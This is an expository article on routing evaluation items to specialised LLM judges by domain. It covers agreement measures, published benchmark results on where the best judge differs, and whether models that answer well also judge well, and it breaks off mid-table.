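# Routing evaluations to specialised LLM judges by domain competence

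## What does it mean to route evaluations among LLM judges?

An LLM judge is a language model that scores other models' answers, compares them or marks them as correct. Developers use LLM judges because expert graders are slow and expensive, while simple automatic measures, such as counting the words an answer shares with a reference answer, miss much of what makes an answer good. Usually one judge grades a whole evaluation. With routing, the evaluator instead keeps several judges and sends each item to the one most likely to judge it correctly, most often based on the item's subject.

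In an invented example, a team tests a new assistant on 300 questions, 100 each from law, medicine and programming. When asked whether a landlord may keep a deposit, the assistant cites a repealed statute. When asked for the dose of a drug for a patient with failing kidneys, it gives the dose for a healthy adult. When asked for a function that merges overlapping date ranges, it writes one that fails when two ranges share an endpoint. All three answers read well. To catch the errors, a single judge would need to know current law and pharmacology and be able to trace code line by line, and there is no particular reason to expect one model to be the best available at each.

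A judge's rank can depend on what it is judging. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on several benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, where the reference verdicts are human preferences between two answers, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where they record objective correctness in areas such as mathematics and coding. The benchmarks differ in much besides subject, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of domain itself, but it does suggest that a single overall ranking of judges is a poor guide.

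### Judges, rosters and labelled sets

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the practice as using language models to evaluate objects, actions or decisions by predefined rules, criteria or preferences. Formally, a model produces the verdict from the material under evaluation combined with a context, which is often the prompt containing the grading instructions. Under this definition, a judge is a model plus its instructions, so one model with two different grading prompts counts as two judges. The survey also counts reward models as judges. These are models trained to score answers or pick the better of two, usually to supply the training signal for another model.

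An LLM judge usually does one of three tasks. It may score a single answer, say from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. It may compare two answers and pick the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Gu and colleagues report that models and humans agree more closely on comparisons than on scores. Or it may mark an answer correct or incorrect. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a test of computer-using agents on healthcare paperwork, GPT 5.4 marks whether an agent completed each of 521 subtasks.

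The roster is the fixed set of judges available to a router, and the router is the rule or trained model that selects one or more of them to evaluate each item. A domain is a subject or type of task, such as law, medicine or code, that the router can identify before it calls any judge. "Items that judge A gets wrong" can't be used as a domain, though it would be ideal for routing, because nobody can tell which items belong to it without both a verdict and a reference.

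Judging accuracy is how often a judge's verdicts match trusted reference verdicts on the same items. Measuring it requires a labelled set, meaning items with reference verdicts from experts or from an objective check such as running code against tests. For *HealthAdminBench*, human reviewers re-examined 60 of the judge's decisions without seeing its verdicts. Their reviews matched the judge's verdicts in 112 of 120 cases (93.3%, 95% confidence interval 87.4% to 97.1%).

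### Measuring agreement

Raw accuracy flatters a judge when one verdict is much commoner than the other. Suppose experts mark 80 of 100 answers correct and 20 incorrect. A judge that marks everything correct agrees with them 80 times. A second judge also marks 80 answers correct, but is right about 70 of those and about 10 of the 20 it rejects, so it agrees with the experts 80 times as well. Cohen's kappa tells the two judges apart. It measures agreement between two raters after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

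κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each gave verdicts at random in their usual proportions. For the first judge it is 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.80, so kappa is zero. For the second it is 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38, on a scale where perfect agreement is 1.

The correction can be large in practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) covers 13 studies in which judges agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of items, and cites one dataset where raw agreement was 80% but kappa was 0.59. Norman and colleagues report a bigger drop for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge on MT-Bench, which matched the human verdict 85% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. Chance probably explains only part of that gap. The raw figure excludes items that humans called a tie, and if the remaining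 verdicts split evenly between the two answers, 85% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.70.

A good kappa for a judge depends on how well the human experts agree with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, two experts and three candidate judges graded the same answers to 101 tasks. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.589, and two of the judges, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, agreed with the experts slightly more, at 0.603 and 0.605. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), the human raters' kappa with each other was 0.801, so a judge at 0.60 would have agreed with them much less than they agreed with each other.

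Kappa concerns individual verdicts, but evaluators often care more about the final order of the systems under test. A common measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one. When there are no ties, tau is the number of pairs the two rankings order alike minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. If experts rank four assistants W, X, Y, Z and a judge ranks them W, Y, X, Z, the rankings agree on five of the six pairs, and tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) uses both measures, with kappa for relevance labels on search results and tau for the resulting order of search systems.

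A judge that scores every answer one point lower than the experts do will rank the answers identically but almost never give the same mark. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, therefore reports kappa on the pass/fail decision as well as correlations. In a small study of human-rights cases, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three recent judges ranked the tested settings in the same order as the human annotators and matched their labels for whether something occurred 96% to 98% of the time. Yet GPT-5.5, the judge that followed the humans' scores most closely, reached a correlation of only 0.33. Item-level agreement matters for routing because a router acts on single items, and a judge that orders whole systems correctly may still be a poor choice for individual cases.

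### The routing rule

In its simplest form, routing is a lookup. The router identifies the domain d of an item x, then calls the judge j in the roster with the largest â(j, d), the share of labelled items in domain d on which j matched the reference verdict. The hat marks an estimate, since the labelled set is only a sample.

Suppose the team in the invented run has three judges, with these true accuracies in per cent:

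| | Law | Medicine | Code | All items, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 86 | 74 | 80 | 80.0 |
| Judge B | 78 | 84 | 76 | 79.3 |
| Judge C | 75 | 77 | 88 | 80.0 |
| Best judge in each domain | 86 | 84 | 88 | 86.0 |

A and C tie as the best single judge, at 80% accuracy. Sending law to A, medicine to B and code to C raises accuracy to 86%, which means 42 wrong verdicts over 300 items instead of the 60 that A or C alone would give. B is the weakest judge overall, so an evaluator choosing only one judge would drop it, but it is worth including for medicine alone.

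The gain from routing depends on the mix of items. If 80% were code and the rest split evenly, C alone would reach 85.6% and routing 87.4%, so routing may not be worth the trouble. Mislabelling the domain of one item in ten, with the errors spread evenly, would lower routing's accuracy only from 86% to about 85%. Errors in the table of accuracies can do more harm. If the table ranked the judges so wrongly that the router sent law to C, medicine to A and code to B, routing would be right 75% of the time, which is worse than using any single judge.

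The 86% ceiling applies only to rules that route by domain alone. Judge A errs on 14 of every 100 law items, and B or C may be right about some of them. An oracle router, a hypothetical router that always picks a correct judge when the roster has one, would get those items right too. Its accuracy is the highest that any router could achieve with a given roster.

### Panels, cascades and model routers

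Routing as described here takes one call per item, or 300 calls in the invented run. With a panel, the evaluator calls several judges on each item and combines their verdicts, for instance by majority vote, so three judges would take 900 calls. With a cascade, the evaluator calls a second judge only when the first judge's verdict is uncertain. If that happened on one item in five, the run would take 360 calls.

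A cascade therefore depends on the first judge's confidence, which can be a weak signal. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a study that planted errors in clinical cases, asked judges for the probability that an action was unsafe. Many gave a high probability but still returned a verdict of "safe". A domain router avoids this problem because it chooses a judge before any judge has seen the item, but for the same reason it can't react when a case turns out to be hard. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) use a mixed design in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*. They drop judges that duplicate others, call some judges on every item, and reserve specialists for the slices where they help. A slice is any declared subset of items, grouped by domain, difficulty, source or kind of failure.

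Much work on "LLM routing" is about choosing which model should answer a user's question, rather than which should judge an answer. *RouteJudge* (2026) is an example despite its name. It describes a platform where competing routers each recommend a model for a question within a budget, and users choose between two anonymous answers. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) also addresses who should answer, and recommends a domain classifier as a first filter, so that medical questions go to one designated model by default. Routing evaluations uses much the same methods, but the answer already exists, and a good choice of model yields a more accurate verdict on it. Results about which model answers best can't be applied to choosing a judge without further evidence.

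### Older selection methods

Choosing the best judge for each item is a version of a problem older than language models. Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, gave the classic statement of it, which is to choose from a given collection the algorithm that will do best on each instance of a problem. In pattern recognition the same idea became dynamic classifier selection. Woods, Kegelmeyer and Bowyer (1997), in *Combination of multiple classifiers using local accuracy estimates*, rated each classifier by its accuracy in a small region around the new item. Cruz, Zakane and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Ensemble Selection VS K-NN*, describe the usual procedure, which finds the labelled examples nearest the new item (seven, in their experiments), computes each classifier's accuracy on them, and uses the most accurate classifier to label the item. Because the neighbours are used only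 to measure accuracy, the method can succeed even where most of them belong to the wrong class. Across 30 datasets, the best technique for selecting a single classifier averaged 79.9% accuracy, against 77.4% for copying the majority label of the seven neighbours. The best technique for selecting a group of classifiers reached 83.9%, an early hint that relying on one well-chosen judge may not be the best approach. Cruz and colleagues also stress that these methods are sensitive to how the region is defined. A domain is a region defined by hand, and "law" may be too broad for a judge that is reliable on contracts but poor on asylum.

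### What a router should rank by

In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) make a general case for specialised judges, as part of an approach they call Expert Orchestration. Most of them work at Martian, which develops model routers. They argue that no single model can be best at every task, and compare trying to build one to asking a general practitioner to perform brain surgery. They also think specialists are easier to improve, because a narrow field has clearer ground truth and needs fewer tests, human experts can contribute their knowledge, and fixing one specialist doesn't affect the others. They propose that independent judges assess many models, and that a router use those assessments to choose which model answers each user's question.

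This supports routing evaluations only indirectly. The judges in the proposal specialise by quality, such as factual accuracy, legality or ethics, whereas a domain router needs judges that differ by subject. The proposal's router sends questions to answering models, and the performance results that Quirke and colleagues cite come from that setting. They also invoke Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a group of independent voters, each right more often than not, is more accurate than its individual members, but this supports using a panel rather than routing. The claim that competence is uneven and should be measured does apply to routing evaluations, though a specialist may not score better than a generalist. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, the medically trained MedGemma 27B did worse as a judge than the general Gemma 3 27B, particularly on errors in medication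 doses.

A router might rank its judges by generative capability, which is how well a model itself answers a domain's tasks, or by judging accuracy. Public leaderboards often provide the first at no cost to the evaluator. Measuring the second requires a labelled set, which in law or medicine means paying experts. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal practice, measured judging accuracy by having three legal experts grade each response in a sample of at least 10% of the questions from every legal area. It chose Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview from three candidate judges because that model's scores followed the experts' most closely.

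Routing by leaderboard assumes that the model that answers best in a domain also judges best there. In the invented run, suppose that C is best at answering medical questions, while A still leads in law and C in code. The router would then send medical evaluations to C, which judges them with 77% accuracy, instead of B, at 84%. Overall accuracy would be 83.7%, still better than any single judge, but more than a third of the gain from routing would be lost.

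## Do judges differ enough by domain for routing to help?

In the invented run, routing raised accuracy from 80% to 86% because a different judge led in each domain. Suppose the team now adds judge D, which is right on 88% of law items, 86% of medical items and 90% of code items. D is at least as good as the others in every domain, so routing gains nothing over sending D every item. D's own accuracy still varies by domain, but routing helps only if the best judge differs between domains.

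The most that a domain router can gain over the best single judge is

gain = Σ_d w_d · max_j a(j, d) − max_j Σ_d w_d · a(j, d)

where w_d is the share of items in domain d and a(j, d) is the true accuracy of judge j there. Before the minus sign the evaluator picks a judge for each domain, and after it one judge for everything. The gain is never negative, and it is zero exactly when one judge is at least as good as every other in every domain.

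Published tables contain estimates of a(j, d), and noise in those estimates exaggerates the gain from routing. For example, suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time in every domain, and each is tested on 50 items in each of four domains. If their errors are independent, the best score in a domain will average between 86% and 87% by luck, while the best overall score will average about 83%. The table would show a gain of about three points when the true gain is zero. Real judges share many errors, which reduces this exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it.

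The answer also depends on what "domain" means. Researchers use the word for subjects such as chemistry, task formats such as scoring a conversation, and kinds of mistake such as a fabricated citation. A router often can't choose a judge by the kind of mistake, because no judge has identified the mistake yet.

### Where the leader changes

Reward models provide the clearest case. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 judges on 1,865 prompts in six domains. In most domains, the judge must find the one good answer among four. The table shows percentage scores for the best reward model, the best LLM judge trained for evaluation, and the best general model.

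| Domain | Prompts | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | LMUnit (72B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 |
| Average | | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro beats the overall leader by 12.2 points in mathematics. The 95% margin on that difference is roughly 7.5 points if the two judges' errors are independent, so the lead is probably real. Its 18-point deficit on focus is probably real too. LMUnit's 2.6-point lead in factuality has a margin of about 4.4 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

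Mathematics, which here includes some physics and chemistry, is the only category defined by subject. A router could also recognise prompts with precise instructions, such as a ban on the letter "u". But factuality and focus both use ordinary user questions. They differ mainly in their bad answers, which are subtly false in factuality and drift off topic in focus, so a router that reads only the question would struggle to tell the two categories apart.

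Malik and colleagues also trained reward models, and their results suggest that a judge's strengths depend on both its base model and its training data. In mathematics, reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B beat ones built on 70B Llama models. One set of training data helped most with focus and safety, and another helped most with factuality. But combining the two sets gave a better average score than either alone, so a developer can sometimes build the strengths of two specialists into one judge.

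In *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), the leader changed until a much stronger judge arrived. The benchmark has 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one subtly wrong, all written by GPT-4o. Each LLM judge sees a pair in both orders and fails if it contradicts itself. Leaving out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, four different judges led:

- On knowledge, the small reward model GRM-Gemma-2B got 97 of 154 pairs right, one more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
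- On reasoning, InternLM2-20B-Reward got 68 of 98.
- On mathematics, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B got 47 of 56.
- On coding, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 27 of 42.

Tan and colleagues later tested o3-mini at high reasoning effort, and it came first in all four domains, with 67.5% on knowledge, 89.8% on reasoning, 87.5% on mathematics and 100% on coding. It beat o1-preview by only two pairs in knowledge and one in mathematics, but a router that picked the best judge for each domain would still have picked o3-mini every time.

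Newer models leave much less room for routing to help. In *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026), two Qwen3.5 judges, one with only 9 billion parameters, scored 82% to 91% on the same 56 mathematics pairs and 86% to 96% on the 98 reasoning pairs, depending on the scoring method. The choice of method mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Breaking the results down further by subject doesn't help much either, because some subjects have very few pairs. For example, physics scores of 90.9% and 100% probably differ by one pair in eleven.

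### Domains that are hard for every judge

A large gap between domains does not by itself justify routing. In *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked experts in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting to write criteria for long professional reports and mark whether each report met them. The full set has 7,347 report-criterion pairs. The researchers tested over 40 judges on half of the set using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to the "met" and "not met" classes.

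GPT-5 at high effort scored 90.2 in physics and 68.2 in chemistry, and most other strong judges showed a similar drop. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge overall, led in chemistry with 70.2. It trailed GPT-5 by 2.9 points in physics, Llama 4 Maverick by 1.5 in finance and GPT-5-mini by 0.2 in consulting. With roughly 900 pairs per domain, a difference of three or four points could be chance, and the uncertainty is even larger because the pairs come from only about ten tasks per domain. There is therefore no good evidence that switching judges would improve scores in chemistry, even though it is a hard domain. Weaker judges were more uneven across domains. Llama 4 Maverick led in finance but scored 25 points less than GPT-5 in physics.

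Wang and colleagues improved their overall score by routing between two settings of one model according to domain. They ran gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning effort on physics, chemistry and questions of style, and at low effort on the rest. The score, which subtracts a penalty for favouring particular models' answers, was 78.2 for this mixture, 75.4 for high effort throughout and 76.7 for low effort throughout. The mixture matched Gemini 2.5 Pro's score at under 2% of its cost. Most of the gain over high effort came from less favouritism, since macro-F1 rose by only 0.3. They chose the routing rule after seeing the results by domain, so 78.2 is probably a little too high.

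An expert field can be hard for LLM judges even when there is no better judge to route to. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of answers to 25 instructions in each field. LLM judges agreed with the experts' overall preference 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, while coin flips would agree about half the time. With 25 instructions per field, the four-point difference means little, and agreement rates alone can't show that another judge would have done better.

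In law, strong judges may be nearly interchangeable when the aim is to rank systems. *Magis-Bench* (2026) used four frontier models to grade 23 models, including at least two of the judges, on 74 questions from Brazilian examinations for judicial posts. The four rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.984, where 1 means identical rankings. Swapping one of these judges for another would therefore barely change the ranking, though judges can agree and all be wrong. *PRBench*, which covers finance and law, found its two best judges so close that it chose the cheaper one, o4-mini.

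Disagreement doesn't guarantee that routing will help either. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on 66% of comparisons between research plans in machine learning, but on only 46% in medicine. At least one of them must often be wrong about the medical plans, but routing requires knowing which one, and agreement rates don't show that.

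### Task format and set-up

Judges may differ more by the form of the task than by its subject. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small judges on marking answers in mathematics, science and general reasoning, with 64,824 judgements per judge in each setting. The top two, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, were effectively tied, finishing 0.04 points apart with a sampling error of about 0.12 points. When the task changed to scoring conversations, Phi-4 fell to ninth and Phi-4-Reasoning rose to first. The exact ranks are uncertain because the conversation test has only 80 items and uses larger models' scores as its reference. However, the correlations with those scores are still far apart, at 0.21 for Phi-4 and 0.57 for Phi-4-Reasoning.

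How much a judge should reason also depends on the task. Laddha and colleagues found that 8 of 13 judges marked mathematics better with a ten-token verdict than with extended reasoning, while 8 of 13 did better with reasoning on general tasks. On one test of pronoun resolution, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's score from 71.4% to 94.6%. Since a judge is a model plus its instructions, a roster could usefully include the same model twice, once with extended reasoning and once without.

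Giving judges tools can reverse their ranking within one domain. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested judges that decide whether a computer-using agent completed its task. When the judges received the run directly, Qwen 3.6 27B reached a balanced accuracy of 77.6% and GPT-5.5 reached 68.6%. When they could inspect the run with tools, GPT-5.5 rose to 80.9% and Qwen fell to 70.4%. An evaluator who used results from one set-up to choose between these judges for the other would pick the less accurate one.

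Judges' performance also varies by criterion. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the best single judge of whether a summary was grounded in its source but among the worst at judging completeness. The evaluator chooses the criterion, so a router can use it to select a judge.

### Kinds of mistake

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested 14 judges on the work of research agents, which search for information over many steps and write a report with citations. They took an agent's work, used a language model to insert one specific error, and had two annotators verify the result. Each judge scored the original and the damaged version separately, and passed only if it gave the original the higher score. A tie counted as a miss, which probably explains some of the very low scores, including 0% for Qwen3-32B on reasoning errors.

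| Where the error lies | Pairs | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 140 | 26.4% | 37.1% | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Tool use | 132 | 54.5% | 50.8% | 53.0% | 27.3% |
| Final report | 200 | 47.5% | 38.0% | 35.0% | 46.5% |

GPT-OSS-120B leads GPT-5.3-Codex by 19 points on reasoning errors but trails it by 27 on tool use. Both gaps are well outside sampling error. The differences among the three closest judges on tool use, and between the top two on reports, are too small to rank them reliably.

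The results for the finer categories are much less reliable. Of 11 errors in which the agent picked the wrong tool, GPT-5.4 caught 10, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 9 and GPT-5.3-Codex caught 7. Detection did depend on the type of failure, as several frontier judges caught wrong tool choices fairly easily but had more trouble with claims that the retrieved sources didn't support.

Even the well-supported differences would be hard for a router to use. Reasoning errors and tool errors occur in the same record of the agent's steps, so the router can't predict which kind a record will contain. The evaluator could ask one judge to check the reasoning and another to check the tool calls, but that requires running two judges on every record.

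In *Time to REFLECT*, changing the grading procedure improved detection of reasoning errors more than switching judges did. When judges scored individual steps instead of whole records, detection rose from 37.1% to 55.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 24.1% to 55.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which narrowed the gap between them from 13 points to 0.3. An evaluator should check whether a gap like this persists under a better grading procedure before building a router around it.

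### Specialists against general models

A specialist judge may be a model trained on a subject, as MedGemma is on medicine, or one trained to judge. There is little evidence about subject-trained judges. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies, of which 43 used general-purpose judges and only six used medically specialised ones.

Training a model to judge can make it much better at judging. On JudgeBench, Skywork's 8B judge scored 53.4%, against 40.9% for the Llama model it was built from. Scores rose in nearly all categories, including from 44.6% to 73.2% in mathematics, but stayed at 33.3% in coding. Judge-trained models have a less dependable advantage over other strong models. *JudgePanel* (2026) found that judge-trained models, including two with 70 billion parameters, didn't consistently beat general ones across four benchmarks.

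A small judge specialised in code came close to much stronger general models but did not beat them. *JURIST* (2026) describes this judge, which picks the best of several candidate programs. Its picks solved 84.7% of problems on a coding benchmark, compared with 86.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6's picks and 85.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5's under the same voting procedure. The judge did beat four public reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

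Specialist judges were better than general ones at checking biology and chemistry answers against a reference. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li et al., 2025) compared xVerify models, which are trained for this task, with general Qwen2.5 models on 3,989 questions. The 9B xVerify model reached 90.0% accuracy in biology and 96.3% in chemistry, compared with 68.7% and 90.1% for the best general model in each subject. Both gaps exceed sampling error. In physics, the 32B Qwen model was slightly ahead, 95.4% to 93.8%, but this difference may be due to chance.

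In mathematics, the choice of judge depends on whether it is worse to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. The 9B xVerify model had the highest accuracy, 83.0%, but accepted only 54% of the correct answers, while Qwen2.5 7B accepted 92%. These comparisons limited each judge to eight tokens of output, so they are weak evidence of how well a strong general model would judge with room to reason.

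The narrowest specialised judges beat general ones most convincingly. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) trained a separate small judge for each search topic on 256 labelled documents. These judges matched human relevance labels better than the prompted LLMs did on every measure. But a specialised judge can fail when the criteria change. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that Granite 3 Guardian, a model trained to detect harmful content, beat a general model of similar size on four test sets but couldn't judge truthfulness at all. The specialised judges in the study generally adapted poorly to custom criteria.

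So a specialist judge is most likely to outperform a general model of similar size when its training labels come from the same narrow task it will judge. A subject label such as "medical" is a much weaker reason to expect the specialist to do better.

### How much room there is

The table compares the best single judge with a router that is given each item's slice and always picks the judge that scores highest on that slice. The RewardBench 2 and ProfBench rows weight every domain equally, and the other rows weight every pair equally.

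| Test | Slices | Best single judge | Best judge per slice | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues | 6 | 84.1 | 88.2 | 4.1 |
| JudgeBench without reasoning models, Tan and colleagues | 4 | 64.3 | 68.3 | 4.0 |
| JudgeBench with reasoning models, Tan and colleagues | 4 | 80.9 | 80.9 | 0.0 |
| ProfBench, Wang and colleagues | 4 | 78.0 | 79.2 | 1.2 |
| REFLECT, *Time to REFLECT* | 3 | 43.2 | 48.9 | 5.7 |

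All the positive gains are likely to be too high, because the same items were used to choose the winning judges and to score them. Some gains also depend on slices that a router couldn't recognise. On REFLECT, a router that could only distinguish an agent's record of steps from its final report would gain 2.1 points instead of 5.7, and a gain of 2.1 is within sampling error. The best-supported gain in the table is 2.0 points on RewardBench 2, from sending only the mathematics to Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reasonable guess is that routing by subject among leading judges gains between zero and two points. Routing may gain more with weaker judges, whose abilities are more uneven, but replacing them with a stronger judge can gain even more. On JudgeBench, perfect domain routing among the older judges reached 68.3%, while o3-mini alone reached 80.9%.

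An oracle router could beat these figures, but it couldn't correct errors that every judge makes, and such errors may be common. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measured judges' agreement on seven sets of graded items, using a version of kappa that penalises larger disagreements more. On five or six of the seven sets, depending on the condition, every pair of judges agreed with each other more than any judge agreed with the reference labels.

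JudgeBench is the only one of these tests where one general judge leads in every domain. On ProfBench, an evaluator could use Gemini 2.5 Pro for everything and lose only about a point. RewardBench 2 is the main counterexample to using one judge for everything, because another judge clearly beats its best overall judge in a subject that a router can recognise.

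## Does a model that answers well also judge well?

If routing by subject gains only a point or two among leading judges, picking the wrong judge for a domain can easily erase that gain. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose that large evaluation systems keep a roster of specialised judges and send each request to the model that answers best in its domain. They expect that model to be the most accurate judge as well. Evaluators can often look up answering ability on public leaderboards.

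A model's answering ability separates weak judges from strong ones, but it is much less reliable for choosing among strong models, which is what a router usually has to do.

### The intuition and an early objection

An early version of the idea comes from machine translation, where Kocmi and Federmann suggested that a model able to translate may also be able to tell good translations from bad. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) quote this in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* and accept part of it. They argue that a model's weakness at a task is a reason to doubt it as a judge of that task, even if comparing answers is easier than writing them. It doesn't follow that a model strong at the task will judge it well.

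The best-known objection comes from *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), which hypothesised that models understand less than one would expect of humans who could produce equally good work. It proposed testing whether a model can pick the right answer from a set of candidates and whether it can answer questions about its own output. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) applied the idea to judging, and gave an example in which GPT-4 answers a question correctly and then misjudges the same answer. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found the problem in newer models too. It tested ten models, including Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, as both generators and evaluators, and the two roles agreed only 46% of the time on correct answers with incomplete reasons.

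These results concern whether a model agrees with itself, but a router compares different models. Even if every model misjudged some of its own answers, the best answerer could still be the best judge.

### Evidence for the shortcut

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 models both as answerers and as judges, with GPT-4o as the reference for both rankings. The models answered prompts from two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and the more technical Arena-Hard, and GPT-4o compared each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model. The models then judged such pairs of answers, and Liu and colleagues used kappa to measure their agreement with GPT-4o. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which can range from −1 to 1, was 0.971 on Arena-Hard, 0.839 on AlpacaEval and about 0.94 on a third benchmark, WildBench.

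These figures exclude every pair on which GPT-4o's verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. That removed 50.7% of the Arena-Hard items and 58.3% of the AlpacaEval items. Without the filter, the correlations were 0.793 and 0.743. Filtering makes sense because if GPT-4o always picks whichever answer comes first, its two verdicts on a pair contradict each other. A consistent judge can match only one of them, while a judge with the same bias matches both. But the filter keeps only the clearer items, and a router has to handle the unclear ones too.

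Using the same reference for both roles probably raises the correlation too. If GPT-4o rates a certain style highly, a model with a similar bias will write answers that GPT-4o rates highly and also pick the answers that GPT-4o would pick. The correlation also depends on how good the reference is. It was about 0.9 on Arena-Hard with Llama 3 70B as the reference, and much lower with small models such as Llama 3 8B.

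Liu and colleagues used their finding to build AlignEval, a benchmark that ranks models by how well they judge 2,671 pairs of answers, without assessing the models' own answers. They compared its ranking of 23 models with the one on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers. The correlation was 0.856 with GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference for judging and 0.885 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. It was still high, at 0.813, when they tested the judges against human preferences on a different set of items. This is the study's fairest test of ranking models by their judging, because humans assess both how well the models judge and how well they answer.

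Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern on tasks with objectively correct answers. They tested 11 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 factual questions and a set of programming tasks. Each model compared its own answer with answers from seven other models, and only pairs with exactly one correct answer counted. The correlation between answering accuracy and judging accuracy was 0.795 for mathematics, 0.708 for factual questions and 0.899 for programming.

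Part of this correlation comes from the design. Suppose two models have no ability to judge and always choose their own answer. The stronger model's answer is correct in 80 of 100 pairs, so it scores 80% as a judge. The weaker model's answer is correct in 30 of 100, so it scores 30%. The stronger model looks like a much better judge only because it answers better.

Real models showed some of this habit. Qwen2.5-72B was the most accurate judge in mathematics, at 92.4%. Yet when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it preferred its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Chen and colleagues call this harmful self-preference. In both areas, stronger models gave fewer wrong answers but tended to prefer them over correct ones more often. The 86% is an average over seven opponents. The weaker opponents were rarely right when Qwen was wrong,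 so their figures probably rest on few items. Against GPT-4o, the figure was 53%.

The judges in these tests gave verdicts without reasoning, and letting them reason first made them less biased. For Qwen2.5-32B in mathematics, harmful self-preference fell from 71% to 56% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and to 35% in a version trained to reason at length. The experiments don't show how well these models compare two answers when both come from other models, which is what a judge on a roster usually does.

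*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 37 models on nine datasets. Among the 21 models with post-training, those that solved more problems also checked solutions more accurately. F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that are accepted, also rose with solving ability, but more slowly when models checked answers from other model families than when they checked their own. Choosing judges by how well they solve problems may therefore work least well for judges unrelated to the models under test, which are otherwise the safest choice.

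### Holding the judged answer fixed

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 21 subtasks, including multiple-choice questions, mathematics and writing. Each model answered 100 questions per subtask and then marked three weaker models' answers as correct or incorrect. Models that answered better were again better judges. Each model also judged better on the questions it had answered correctly. On MMLU Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 of 90.8% when judging answers to questions it had got right, and 35.3% on the rest.

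Two other facts could produce the same gap, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that a model must know the answer to judge well. Questions that one model gets right tend to be easy for other models too, so the answers it judges there are mostly correct. The judges also overestimated the share of correct answers, by 11 to 22 percentage points on MMLU Pro and by 23 to 36 points on writing tasks. A judge that tends to mark answers correct will do well wherever most answers are correct, whether or not it knows the answer itself.

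An invented example with two judges, E and F, shows how to separate the effects. Each judge has answered all the questions itself and marks 200 answers, of which 100 are right and 100 are wrong. The table shows how many of each judge's verdicts were right.

| | E, when its own answer was right | E, when its own answer was wrong | F, when its own answer was right | F, when its own answer was wrong |
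|---|---|---|---|---|
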